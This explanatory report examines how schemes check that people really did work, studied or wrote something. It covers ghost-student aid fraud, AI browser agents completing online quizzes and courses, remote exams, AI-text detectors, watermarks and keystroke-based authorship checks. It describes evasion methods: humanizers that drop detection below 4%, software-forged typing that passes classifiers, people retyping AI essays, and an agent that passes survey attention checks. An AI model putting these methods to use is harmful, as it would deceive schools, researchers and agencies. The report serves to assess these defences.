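Checking photographs for duplicates gives people who fake records a reason to submit new ones, which the check will miss. Wu and colleagues noted that image generators can now keep one person recognisable across many pictures. That consistency makes the set convincing to a human reviewer and would also help it pass a face match. Checking for duplicates is worth doing now, but it will probably become less useful each year, while checks on the phone and the camera become more important. If the new app finds fewer duplicates, anyone who judges it by that number may wrongly conclude that fraud has stopped.

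Photographs already serve as proof of work elsewhere, most visibly in deliveries, where drivers photograph the parcel on the doorstep. A report from around the turn of 2025–26 described a driver who had allegedly submitted an AI-made picture as proof of a delivery, though one case doesn't show how common the practice is. Tan and colleagues' experiment included pictures of delivered parcels, and its results suggest that a company relying on staff to look at doorstep photographs will miss many fakes.

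Delivery companies have customers who know when a parcel hasn't come and have a reason to complain, but a work scheme lacks this protection. When someone invents a day's digging, the people harmed are taxpayers, who never learn of it, or villagers who would have used the pond and may not know that anyone was paid to dig it. The closest substitute is a public list, posted in the village, of who has been paid for what. India already has social audits, in which a community examines the records of its own works, and Buddha wants officials to make the attendance app subject to these audits.

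A volunteering scheme is more like the pond example than the parcel example. If a benefits agency asked volunteers for a photograph at the food bank instead of a letter, only the food bank could say that a volunteer had never been there, but nobody would have shown it the photograph.

### When every check works

If the new app works perfectly, it confirms that the phone is genuine, the location is right, the face is live and belongs to the named worker, and the photo has never been used before. The ministry then knows that she was at the worksite at the beginning and end of the day. She could still have done no work in between, like the people who sat in their cars at the beach clean-up that Cravens described.

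MGNREGA paid by the task, so a worker who finished half of the assigned work earned half the wage, however long it took. Buddha's strongest objection to the 2025 rules is that they added a test of presence to this test of output. A worker who dug the whole trench but appeared in only one of the two photographs would get half pay. The app checks only whether she appears in both, not whether she dug. Requiring photographs as well as measured work is more useful for catching names that belong to no worker than for catching idlers, whom the measurement should already catch.

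Attendance checks and measurements of the work each partly make up for what the other misses. A trench of the right length shows that somebody did the work, but a contractor with an excavator could have dug it in a morning. Live face matching shows who was there but not whether they dug. An official who has both can be fairly confident that these people did this work, but will not know how they divided it, because one measurement usually covers a whole group. The combination still depends on honest measurement, since a complicit engineer can record a trench that does not exist.

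In Jaisalmer, software pointed officials to the suspicious villages, but the inspectors' failure to find the works there was far stronger evidence than the duplicate pictures. A missing pond is much harder to explain than an empty worksite, which may only mean that the labourers had gone home, and inspectors could look for the pond weeks after the supposed digging. Tutoring a child or sorting a crate of vegetables leaves nothing that an inspector could find a month later, so even a perfect attendance app would record only that the volunteer came and went.

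## Do courses and exams still show that a person learned?

In an online course, a college releases student aid, awards credits and issues degrees based on a name, a password and submitted work, with no physical site where staff could check who attends. Thieves have collected aid in other people's names, and students enrolled under their own names can have an AI agent take the course for them.

### Ghost students

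A "ghost student" is an enrolment with no real student behind it. According to *Inside the growing student loan fraud scam* (Blake, 2026), criminals typically use a real American's details, such as a Social Security number and date of birth, to enrol and apply for federal grants and loans. The college receives the money, deducts its fees and refunds the rest to the "student". Community colleges, the public colleges that mostly offer two-year courses, are the favourite target because they admit almost everyone who applies and their low fees leave more to refund.

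Colleges remove students who hand in nothing, so some scammers submit enough work to keep their "ghost students" enrolled until the aid arrives, according to Gerut (2025) in *AI tracked down nearly 80,000 ‘ghost students’*. Local News Matters' *Community colleges use AI to fight fraudsters* (2026) describes other scammers who pass one or two classes in their first term, sign up for a full load in the next, when they qualify for more aid, and disappear once they receive the money.

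Coursework used to limit how many ghost students one person could run. Suppose passing a course by hand takes 100 hours and earns a thief $3,000 per stolen identity. Working 40 hours a week through a 15-week term, the thief could run six identities and make $18,000, or $30 an hour. If an AI model does the coursework, the limit is the number of identities the thief can buy. Software can also submit an application in seconds, while a person used to need 20 to 30 minutes.

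California, with 116 community colleges, has the most detailed figures. Officials thought about 20% of applicants were fake in 2021 and about 34% by spring 2025. That spring, CalMatters (2025) reported that thieves had taken more than $10 million in federal aid and about $3 million in state aid over 12 months, together roughly 0.4% of the approximately $3.2 billion in aid that students at the colleges received.

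Few of the fake applicants obtained any money. For 2024, an Associated Press analysis published by Fortune (2025) counted 1.2 million fraudulent applications, 223,000 suspected fake enrolments and at least $11.1 million that colleges could not recover, or about $50 for each suspected enrolment.

The 0.4% excludes thefts that nobody noticed and harm outside the aid budget. A fake enrolment takes up a place until somebody removes it. One online class in the San Francisco Bay Area filled its 50 places in minutes and had 100 people on the waiting list, but only six of them were real students, according to ABC30's *Ghost Students*. Thieves also harm the people whose identities they use. A man in Wisconsin learned from an investigator in Nebraska that someone had enrolled him in college and applied for about $10,000 of loans in his name, according to ABC News' *'It's appalling': Feds ramp up investigations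 of 'ghost student' fraud* (2026).

Defences can also harm real students. In November 2026, a college district near San Diego responded to a suspected fraud ring by moving some online classes into classrooms (O'Connor and McWhinney, 2026, *Enrollment ‘Fraud Ring’ Forces Some Grossmont-Cuyamaca Online Classes to In-Person Instruction*). That should put off thieves in other countries, but some students choose online classes because they work shifts or look after children.

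### What identity checks have caught

Most California colleges now use software that screens applications for warning signs, such as an internet address in another country or a phone number that matches an applicant at another campus. Known thefts of financial aid fell from about $6.5 million in the first three months of 2025 to about $1.8 million in the same months of 2026, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California community colleges crack down on fake students stealing financial aid* (2026). The Los Rios district, around Sacramento, suspected fraud in 64% of its applications in early 2025 and about 12% a year later.

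The improvement is probably real, though smaller than it looks. Colleges can take months to discover a theft, so the 2026 figure may rise. Los Rios also receives applications only after the state has filtered them, and that filter improved, so part of the district's decline came from the state catching more fakes first.

Thieves exploit the gaps that colleges leave in their identity checks so that honest people can apply. When the Los Angeles district stopped requiring an address from homeless applicants, thousands of applicants said they were homeless. Others posed as under-18s, who cannot open an account with the colleges' main identity service. Closing either gap means asking homeless people and teenagers for evidence that many of them do not have.

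Screening software may also turn away real applicants. Kiran Kodithala, whose company N2N sells the program that most of the colleges use, told Gerut that people aged 18 to 24 often have no credit card, work email or property record to check. His program therefore also checks how applicants fill in the form. He said fraudsters complete as few fields as they can, while regular students list every previous address and school. A real student who is in a hurry, or who has moved too often to remember every address, could look like a fraudster. The California State Auditor's *California Community Colleges* describes a planned audit of whether the colleges' tools could refuse legitimate students.

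The federal government began its own checks in June 2025, when the Department of Education told colleges to verify the identity of many more new students before paying them. It expected the change to affect about 125,000 first-time applicants. Since 26 April 2026, the department has screened every applicant while they complete the aid form, as Federal Student Aid's *FAFSA Real-Time Fraud Detection* (2026) explains:

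1. Applicants whom the software rates as low or moderate risk carry on as normal, though colleges receive a warning about the second group.
2. High-risk applicants must photograph an identity document and take a live picture of themselves on a phone or tablet. They have to do it in one sitting, and the system rejects the form if they fail or give up.
3. The system rejects the highest-risk applicants without offering them the camera check.
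4. A rejected applicant can contact a college, which can check their identity and reverse the decision.

The department also screened forms submitted earlier in the cycle and flagged about 300,000 for colleges to check. It believes that most rejected forms are fraudulent and expects colleges to act on them only if a student gets in touch. NASFAA's *Education Department Launches New FAFSA Fraud Prevention Tool* (2026), from the aid officers' national association, relays their objection that a college cannot tell which rejected forms came from fraudsters and which came from eligible students who could not complete the check. If either gives up without calling, the college sees only a rejected form. Nebraska's figures on lost Medicaid coverage have the same problem.

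Official claims about savings are disputed. The U.S. Department of Education says its 2025 checks saved more than $1 billion, and it has claimed savings of $171 million in California alone. The California figure is 13 times what the colleges knew they had lost in the year to April 2025. A state official said the federal policy had made no difference there because colleges were already doing such checks, and Kodithala said there was "no basis for those numbers". He estimates that N2N has prevented $34 million of fraud since summer 2025, although he has a commercial interest as a software seller. The department may be counting all the aid that fake applicants could have received, including applicants whom colleges would have caught anyway.

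The FBI's totals suggest the same. It knows of 830,000 fraudulent aid accounts and more than $130 million stolen, an average of about $160 an account, so most of them can have produced little or nothing. In October 2026, prosecutors announced the first five charges of a national investigation, over an alleged $2.9 million. Authorities learned of one suspect, who has pleaded not guilty, when his roommate reported that the suspect had tried to recruit him. As in the Texas case of the $12 hours, the information came from an insider, not from the paperwork.

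Congress may make the checks permanent. In June 2026 the House voted 249 to 172 for a bill that would require the department to screen every form and colleges to verify flagged applicants in person or on a live video call before paying them. Thieves have already tried to pass video calls in California by using computer-generated faces.

### When the student is real

No identity check can stop a student who passes it honestly and then has an AI agent take the course. The check can confirm her name, face and bank account, but it can't show whether she did the work.

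Students who cheated with a chatbot used to have to copy each question across, copy the answer back and submit it. Mills's *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces* describes a student who tells a browser to log in to Canvas, the platform many colleges use for their courses, and complete everything due that day. This was already possible in autumn 2025, and Perplexity had made its Comet browser free for students.

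Several people have shown that AI can do online coursework. In September 2025, Norman opened a quiz in his own test course on the learning platform Brightspace and asked Comet for the answers, which it supplied. *Perplexity Comet and online quizzes* (Norman, 2025) notes that the questions were not hard. In October, a web developer posted a video of Comet finishing a course on the teaching site Coursera. The course was called "AI Ethics, Responsibility and Creativity", according to the broadcaster NDTV, and Perplexity's chief executive replied, "Absolutely don't do this." In January 2026, Mills and three other educators demonstrated agents that opened quizzes, read the questions and submitted answers. By February there was a product for this, an agent called Einstein that logs in to Canvas and completes entire online courses by itself, according to *Agentic AI Can Complete Whole Courses for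 Students. Now What?* (Scapin, 2026).

These demonstrations prove that agents can do the work, but they give little evidence of how many students use them. A college would struggle to find out. Norman explained that a login page used to keep AI services out, because the service had to fetch the quiz itself. An assistant inside the browser reads whatever the student has opened, and its activity comes from her usual account on her usual computer. Carleton University's *November Spotlight on AI in Teaching and Learning* warned staff in 2025 that Brightspace could not detect this activity.

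The platforms offered little at first. Instructure, which makes Canvas, issued a brief statement on AI and academic honesty. California Virtual Campus, which coordinates online courses for the state's community colleges, pressed the company to build tools that detect and block agents, but CVC's *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) acknowledged that no single technical fix would work everywhere. Blocking agents could also shut out students who are blind or cannot use a mouse, since they may rely on an assistant to move around the page and the platform would have trouble distinguishing that help from cheating. Blocking also would not stop a student from photographing the screen with a phone.

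Compulsory workplace training is probably even easier to hand over to an AI. Much of it resembles the Coursera course, with some videos, a short quiz and a certificate. Employees often see it as a chore, and an employer may want the certificate mainly to show inspectors that it trained its staff. If so, neither gains much from checking whether the employee learned anything, and the loss falls on whoever gets hurt because a worker did not know a safety rule.

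The problem also affects schemes that rely on colleges. Half-time enrolment satisfies the Medicaid work requirement, and an AI agent could keep someone enrolled for a whole term without that person studying. Course fees would deter many people, though student aid may cover the fees. A state that prefers official records to letters still relies on coursework that nobody watched the student do.

### What each record proves

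Many schemes treat time spent and knowledge gained as the same thing, and no single record is good evidence of both.

| Record | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Online attendance log | Someone, or some program, used the account at those times | Who it was and whether they studied |
| Completion certificate | The account finished every required step | Who did the steps and what they remember |
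| Professional development hours | A professional or a course provider reported the time | Whether the professional paid attention or learned anything |
| Portfolio | The work exists, and an expert can judge its quality | Who made it and with how much help |
| Supervised exam | This person could answer these questions on that day | How long they studied and whether they can do the job |
| Oral exam | This person can explain the subject and respond to questions | Whether nerves or language hid what they knew |

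Many professions require their members to complete a number of professional development hours each year. Regulators like these hours in large part because they are easy to add up. A sign-in sheet at a live seminar is better evidence of the hours than a log from a website, but it doesn't show that the person paid attention. A portfolio shows finished work but not the effort behind it, since an excellent design may have taken its owner ten minutes with an AI tool. Portfolios are much more informative when the owner has to explain the choices in them to someone who knows the field.

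A certificate from a real school can also be false. People in Florida sold more than 7,600 nursing diplomas and transcripts from three real schools to buyers who had not done the coursework, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Operation Nightingale*. The buyers still had to pass the national licensing exam, which kept out those who knew too little. Some passed, and the exam could not show that they had skipped the training.

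A scheme has to decide whether it is paying for skills or for time spent. If a training benefit exists to give people skills, a supervised test at the end could replace the hours requirement. Someone who learned the material in 20 hours, or from an AI tutor, would deserve the same credit as someone who took 80. If the aim is to keep claimants occupied, as with a work requirement meant to deter people who have other jobs, a test is useless, because people who already know the subject would pass it without putting in the hours.

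### Exam bodies and the return to the hall

During the pandemic, many exam bodies let candidates take exams at home under remote supervision. Typically, the candidate holds an identity document up to a webcam and shows the room to the camera. Software restricts what the computer can open and records the screen, the sound and the candidate's face. A person watches live or reviews the recording, often after a program has marked moments that look suspicious, such as a long look away from the screen.

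If they work, the restrictions stop an agent from operating in the same browser. A candidate can still get around them with a second device outside the camera's view, a helper nearby or someone else sitting the exam under the candidate's name. AI has made the second device far more useful, because a hidden phone was once good for looking things up and can now give access to a model that answers the whole question. More intrusive monitoring may not help much, because a person can read a screen without making any unusual movement. It also flags innocent behaviour, so a candidate with a tic or poor eyesight may look suspicious throughout.

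The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a British accountancy body with almost 260,000 members, decided to end most remote exams. It stopped selling new remote sittings of its on-demand exams on 4 November 2025, and it has held its scheduled exams in centres since March 2026. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* lists an exception for countries where it has no centre, and its sustainability diploma stays remote everywhere. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, said that cheating methods had outpaced the safeguards, according to *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026), a note by the law firm Kingsley Napley.

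ACCA's explanation doesn't include figures for how many candidates cheated, so outsiders can't tell how large the problem was. Some students said they would watch whether pass rates fell in March 2026, but a fall could reflect either earlier cheating or tired candidates in unfamiliar rooms. Comparing candidates who had always used exam centres with those who had to switch would be more informative, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

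Most candidates were already using centres, so the change did not affect them, but others now have to travel a long way. PQ magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* (2025) collected complaints that Northern Ireland had one centre, that Devon and Cornwall had none, and that one student faced a 280-mile round trip. At 50 miles an hour, that is more than five and a half hours of driving for one paper, and perhaps a night in a hotel and a day's lost pay. The travel is an ordeal in Nichols and Zeckhauser's sense, but its burden depends on where candidates live and doesn't identify those who know accountancy.

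Disabled candidates may lose more. ACCA promises them adjustments inside its centres. Kingsley Napley's note says that medical needs may also justify a remote exam, but ACCA's own FAQs give only the lack of a centre as a reason. Extra time helps someone who writes slowly, but not someone who cannot leave the house or whose condition makes a room full of strangers the main difficulty.

The exception for countries without exam centres creates a smaller problem, because it gives a candidate who wants to cheat a reason to claim to be in one of those countries. ACCA cancels the result of anyone who sits a remote exam in a different country from the one they booked. To enforce that rule, ACCA has to know where the candidate's computer is, but a login's apparent location can be wrong. Colleges in California have seen one applicant appear to log in from Nairobi and, minutes later, from Virginia.

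### Asking the student

Oral examiners don't need to search a room or inspect a file, because they can ask follow-up questions about whatever the candidate has just said. A student who had an AI agent do the whole course would still have to learn the material to discuss it, which is what the college wants.

Oral exams take less staff time than people might expect. Suppose a course has 200 students. Marking a written exam at 15 minutes a script takes 50 hours, and five invigilators for three hours bring the total to 65. Giving each student a 15-minute oral exam with one examiner takes 50 hours in total. A second examiner, which is a sensible protection against bias, raises that to 100. Scheduling is the harder problem, since a lecturer can mark scripts in the evening but has to examine students when they are available.

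Colleges could question only some students. If a lecturer with a class of about 200 talked for ten minutes with a random fifth of the students after each of five assignments, the conversations would take about 33 hours over the course. A student who used an agent for all five assignments would have a 67% chance of being questioned at least once. By the inequality applied earlier to the food bank letter, that would deter most people if the questions reliably revealed the use of an agent and the penalty were heavier than repeating the assignment.

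A conversation can also fail honest students, because some freeze when questioned, stammer, or are working in a second language. Written exams can be marked without names, but an oral examiner hears the student's accent. A lecturer who takes hesitation as proof of cheating will accuse students who did the work, so a poor answer is better treated as a reason for a second conversation or a supervised test.

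Distance is a problem for oral exams too, because a student on video could have a second screen, hidden from the examiner, on which a model suggests answers as the examiner speaks. Quick follow-up questions make this harder, but they will probably help less as models get faster. Students who live far away could instead take the exam at a nearby library or school with a member of staff in the room, as distance-learning students did long before webcams. This would save the student the 280-mile trip, but the college would have to trust the local staff to supervise the exam properly.

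## Can text, or a record of typing, show that a person wrote it?

Most people write without anyone watching. Students finish essays at home, volunteers fill in reflective logs in the evening, and survey panellists answer questions on their own computers. A school or agency that receives the work can examine the text, ask for a record of how the writer produced it, or accept the writer's word.

### What detectors catch

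An AI-text detector estimates how likely it is that a language model wrote a text. Developers usually train one on many texts by people and by language models to tell them apart by their words and phrasing. Other detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, because AI text tends to be more predictable than a person's. Both kinds produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also wrongly flags more human writing.

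In tests, the best detectors rarely mistake human writing for AI writing. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detection on 36,427 documents, including student essays, news and fiction. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, caught 97% of the texts that AI had written entirely and flagged none of 9,687 English texts by people. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model, also caught 97% when the researchers simply asked it who had written each text, and it wrongly flagged one human text. One of the paper's authors works at Pangram, but the finding that ordinary AI models match the company's product does little to promote it.

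Other researchers have tested Pangram's detector on harder material. For *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 language models rewrite abstracts (short summaries of scientific papers) from before ChatGPT, working from lists of each abstract's key points. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a model polish or rewrite 642 published abstracts, then put the results through a "humanizer", a program that rewords text so that detectors miss it. The two teams used different versions of the detector.

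| Text given to Pangram's detector | Share flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Human texts of many kinds | 0 of 9,687 | Desai and colleagues |
| Human abstracts, 2009–2018 | 1 of 5,000 | Nakajima and Mizuno |
| Human abstracts, 2013–2015 | 0 of 306 | Karr and colleagues |
| Text written entirely by AI | 97% | Desai and colleagues |
| Abstracts that AI rewrote from key points | 20% to 94%, depending on the AI model | Nakajima and Mizuno |
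| Human abstracts that AI polished | 64% of older ones, 80% of recent ones | Karr and colleagues |
| AI versions after a humanizer | Under 4% | Karr and colleagues |

On this evidence, a flag is a fairly strong sign that AI touched the words, but a missing flag is little evidence either way. A writer who had AI polish her own abstract was far more likely to be flagged than one who had AI write the whole abstract and then disguised it. However, Karr and colleagues asked the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes beyond correcting grammar.

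Detectors also go out of date. Nakajima and Mizuno trained one on abstracts rewritten by OpenAI's GPT-4, and it caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI model from GPT-5 onward. The detector had learned the words GPT-4 favours, and later models can favour quite different ones. Running 23 detectors together, one for each model, solved this problem but wrongly flagged about one human abstract in eight, because each detector added its own mistakes. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged under 1% of human abstracts but missed a third of the newest model's rewrites.

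Tools also disagree about what counts as AI writing. Desai and colleagues classed any text that had passed through a language model as AI prose, including a set in which the model had typically changed only 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only if a model has edited it by more than a certain amount. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram's detector with its rival GPTZero on the same 1,000 articles, and the two disagreed on 118. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that both detectors rarely labelled pre-ChatGPT essays as AI, but that false accusations rose when "mixed" labels also counted as AI use, especially with Pangram.

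The human texts in these tests are mostly old, because only old text is certainly free of AI. Of the abstracts in Karr and colleagues' sample published between 2023 and 2025, 15% were flagged, with rates ranging from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology. Theologians may use AI more than chemists do, or their prose may resemble AI's, and nobody can tell which from the abstracts alone.

### False accusations

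A detector's score can do serious damage when an institution treats it as proof. Adelphi University in New York concluded that Orion Newby, then a first-year student, had used AI to write a history essay. Turnitin, software that many universities use to check coursework, had given the essay an AI score of 100%, according to the law firm Steptoe. Newby lost his internal appeal and sued. Rutgers Bloustein School's *Samuel Quoted in AI Lawsuit Against Student* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a state judge called the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered the university to clear his record.

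Turnitin tells schools not to rely on its AI-detection score alone. According to ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*, the company acknowledged in 2023 that its software wrongly flagged 4% of human-written sentences. At that rate, a 50-sentence essay written by a person would have two sentences wrongly flagged on average.

Two literary prizes had similar disputes in 2026. Readers accused Jamir Nazir, a Trinidadian writer, of using AI for a story that had won the Caribbean section of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, recounts that someone ran every winning story since 2012 through Pangram's detector, which flagged Nazir's story and those of two other writers. According to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026), the organisers examined the regional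 winners' drafts, timestamped documents, notes and outlines and concluded that none of them had used AI. Nazir then won the overall prize.

In the autumn, The Atlantic reported that Pangram's detector had classified Simbarashe Kundizeza's winning story for the Caine Prize for African Writing as AI-generated, apart from a quoted poem. Kundizeza denied it. The prize interviewed him, analysed the metadata of his drafts (which records when files were created and changed) and let the award stand (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*).

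With five regional winners a year, the Commonwealth prize would have produced about 75 winning stories since 2012. If the detector wrongly flagged one human text in 5,000, it would have about a 1.5% chance of wrongly flagging any of them. So if the organisers are right, the detector probably errs much more often on this kind of fiction than on the texts in the tests. The organisers had better evidence than their critics, because they saw the drafts as well as the finished stories. But both reviews were internal, so outsiders have to trust the organisers' account.

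NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) notes that all the authors accused in that year's prize scandals were nonwhite. Sarah Gilbert, a researcher who moderates AskHistorians, an online forum where experts answer history questions, describes a similar pattern there in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026). Those accused are often people learning English, especially from former Commonwealth countries, and people with disabilities. She adds that the moderators have sometimes banned real people after mistaking them for bots.

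A relying party might hope to identify a text's author as well as rule out AI, and for some people this is possible. When Desai and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous, unpublished reviews of scientific papers, it named the right reviewer for 55%. But success depends on how much of a person's writing the model has seen. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, named the right author for under 2% of texts by people it had said it did not know. Most volunteers and benefit claimants would be in that group.

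### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI company puts into text as its model generates it. In a well-known design that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret rule uses the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured words. The model chooses favoured words slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone who has the rule can count the favoured words.

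Suppose a watermark favours half the vocabulary at each step. A person who doesn't know the rule would use about 100 favoured words in a 200-word letter, give or take about 7. A letter with 140 would have 40 more than average, almost six times that margin, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance. A 20-word note is too short to give such confidence, and text that allows little choice of words, such as an address or a standard form, can't give it either.

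Watermarks are more useful for proving that AI wrote something than for proving that a person did. A text without one may come from a model whose maker doesn't add them, or from a watermarked model whose output somebody later paraphrased. A claimant who wants to avoid the mark can choose a model that doesn't add one.

### What typing records

A computer can record how a text was written as well as the final text. This process evidence includes saved drafts, deletions, pasted passages and the time between keystrokes. Some tools replay the whole session, so a teacher can watch an essay being written. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who have built their own writing platform, report in *HUMANLY* that Turnitin, Grammarly and GPTZero all offer replays.

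People type familiar words in bursts, slow down for awkward ones and stop to think. One common measure of this unevenness is the standard deviation of the gaps between keystrokes divided by their average. If a program alternates gaps of 50 and 60 milliseconds, its score is about 0.09. If a person leaves nine gaps of 150 milliseconds and then pauses for two seconds, the score is about 1.7.

In *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, Condrey (January 2026) trained five classifiers on seven keystroke measures, using 13,000 typing sessions by 1,060 people and 5,000 simulated sessions in which a program entered the text. All five separated the people from the program perfectly. Condrey then generated 2,000 false sessions in which software imitated the timing of human typing, and the classifiers labeled at least 99.8% of these as human.

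The classifiers had not been trained on such forgeries, so adding them to the training data would probably help. Raising the threshold alone would not help, because when Condrey set it high enough to refuse 33% of genuine typists, 44% of the most convincing forgeries still passed.

### When a person retypes AI text

Forging a typing record with software requires tampering with the recording, which a locked-down exam browser can prevent. But a person can read an AI-written essay from a phone and type it out without any tampering, producing a real typing record for an essay they didn't write. At 50 words a minute, a 500-word essay takes ten minutes.

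The direct evidence on this comes from 34 sessions, not 13,000. Volunteers retyped AI-written essays in these sessions, and all 34 passed as human. With so few sessions, the true pass rate could be as low as 90%. Condrey also pooled these with sessions from other collections in which people copied out text, and all 879 sessions in the pool passed.

If the gaps between keystrokes depended only on the letters typed and the typist's hands, an observer could not use them to tell whether she was composing or copying. Composing involves more pauses for thought, so the gaps do contain some information. But in the sessions with AI essays the difference was so slight that, by Condrey's calculation, even the best possible classifier using the variation in timing would be wrong 47% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In an earlier study, where people copied set phrases, the difference was larger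 and the error rate was 26%.

Retyping leaves the words unchanged, however, so a text detector can still flag them. Checking both the text and the typing record is stronger than checking either alone, because a cheat would have to disguise the text and then type it. That would still take far less time than writing an essay, and a humanizer can disguise the text in seconds.

A language model can also fake the early drafts of a finished story, complete with crossed-out ideas, and the owner of a file can often change its dates. A version history kept by an online service is harder to fake, and so is an interview in which the writer has to explain why a character changed between drafts.

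### Proposed repairs

Condrey works at Writerslogic, which builds keystroke-analysis systems, and has proposed two alternatives to the methods he criticised. He therefore has an interest in showing that timing alone is not enough, though his argument about retyping doesn't depend on who makes it.

In *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, Condrey (2026) proposes checking whether a writer slows down before difficult passages, since composing a complicated sentence takes more thought than copying one. He reports correlations between difficulty and delay of 0.35 to 0.55 for people composing text and below 0.15 for people copying it. Those figures come from different datasets with different people and tasks, which may explain part of the gap.

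He also trained a classifier on seven typing measures, including an approximation of this correlation, and tested it on sessions by 4,971 writers. Given one genuine session and one fake, it would rank the genuine one higher 83% of the time. That is much better than chance but far too weak to justify punishing anyone. The fakes were pasted text and forged timing, so the test did not include a person retyping AI text.

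Condrey acknowledges that the writers were mostly university-educated adults working on desktop keyboards. People writing in a second language may pause over unfamiliar words even when they are copying, so the system could mistake copying for composing. Blind people who use screen readers and people with impaired movement pause for other reasons. A determined cheat could also memorise the text and rehearse the pauses. Condrey estimates that this would take 30 to 60 minutes for 1,500 words, about as long as writing them, but that seems too little writing time for many students.

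Typing records are sensitive, because they can identify a person and reveal stress or early signs of Parkinson's disease. Condrey (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation*, therefore uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The system works as follows:

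1. The writer's own computer records the typing and summarises it every 30 seconds.
2. It also runs a chain of calculations that nobody can speed up by using more machines, so that a forger cannot produce an hour's evidence in a minute.
3. It creates a proof that the typing measures fall within the normal human range and that the records follow one another in order.
4. The school or publisher checks the proof and learns only whether the session passed.

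The proof for an hour of writing is tiny and takes about 23 seconds to create on a recent laptop. It shows that a person wrote the text but not who, so a school would need to check identity separately.

The cryptography is much better established than the claim about authorship. Condrey tested the system only against simulated attackers, and those who knew its rules passed almost every time. He calculates that extra checks would cut their chance of passing an hour-long session to below one in a trillion. He gets that figure by multiplying the odds of passing 96 separate checks, but a forger whose method passes one check will probably pass the next.

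Condrey's system tries to catch people who retype text by looking at how much they revise. People who are composing go back and change things, while copyists mostly correct typing mistakes. The version he favours would reject 4.1% of genuine writers and accept 6.3% of people who only retype. It would also treat a novelist typing up a handwritten notebook as a copyist. These rates are based on a collection of academic writing, but Condrey gives its number of writers as 143 in this paper and 10 in his paper on cognitive signatures. He also says the system can't reliably catch someone who writes part of a text and pastes in AI passages for the rest.

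Zhu and colleagues built Humanly, a platform that lets the person setting a task decide how much AI help to allow. The writer works inside the platform, which records typing, pasting and any use of its built-in AI assistant, then issues a signed certificate with a replay. The university researchers released the software and its code for free.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether Humanly could tell people from an AI agent that controls the browser. It caught 17 of 20 agent sessions and wrongly flagged none of 17 human ones, but with so few human sessions, the true rate of false accusations could be as high as 16%. In a separate survey, people who read the certificates rated the platform more highly than people who had to write while being recorded, some of whom were uneasy about it. The researchers say that a writer can still type in AI text from another device, and that the certificate does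 not settle who wrote the text.

### Signing a statement

The easiest evidence to provide is a declaration. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, issues a "Human Authored" mark for books. When the mark launched in January 2025, authors registered a title and signed an agreement that a person had written the text, which allowed minor help such as spelling checks. The Guild controls who may use the mark, but it relies on the author's signed statement that a person wrote the book.

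The Caine Prize now asks for AI declarations from publishers who submit stories and from every shortlisted writer, according to Mutsaka. A publisher usually knows only what the writer has told it, so its declaration adds little independent evidence. But a writer who has signed a declaration cannot later claim they were never told the rule, and a false one gives the organiser clear grounds to withdraw a prize. In the earlier inequality, a declaration can raise the penalty but not the chance of being caught. Honest writers may also stop entering if the wording is so broad that using a grammar checker would make their declaration false.

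### Survey answers from verified people

Survey companies faced this problem sooner than most because they pay large numbers of strangers small sums to answer questions online. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood published a study of an AI agent he had built to take surveys. The agent passed 99.8% of the standard attention checks used to catch careless or automated respondents. It also got past questions meant to expose language models, which can easily answer them when people almost never can. People no longer need to build such an agent, since Perplexity's ordinary browser can complete a survey, as described earlier.

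As with online courses, an identity check cannot stop a verified person from handing the work to an agent. Prolific, a large panel company, describes its response in *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* It checks participants' identity documents before they join. During a survey, it can also run what it calls bot authenticity checks, which combine more than 20 signals, such as mouse movements, pace and clicks. It says these checks were 100% accurate in its own testing, but it keeps some details secret so that cheats cannot avoid them.

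Since 31 March 2026, Prolific has promised researchers credit worth double the cost of any submission that these checks flag as "low authenticity". The promise does not cover submissions marked "mixed", submissions that only the researcher suspects, or submissions from agents that pass the checks.

The guarantee also doesn't cover people who copy answers from a chatbot. Prolific has a separate check for AI text pasted into written answers, but its results do not qualify for a refund. Someone who reads an answer on a phone and types it in poses the same problem as the student with the essay. Prolific also tells researchers not to use the bot checks in studies that require assistive technology, because they may flag disabled participants by mistake.

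The same problem affects Zhu and colleagues' test of Humanly. They recruited participants through Prolific, so their measurement of false accusations depends on those participants having done their own typing.

### How much help still counts as one's own work

All these checks depend on someone having decided what the writer was supposed to do alone. Karr and colleagues describe two students, one who develops an argument and asks AI to improve the wording, and another who has AI produce the whole draft. A detector may flag both, so a school that allows AI editing cannot tell from a flag which student broke the rules. Forbidding all AI editing would deny help to students writing in a second language.

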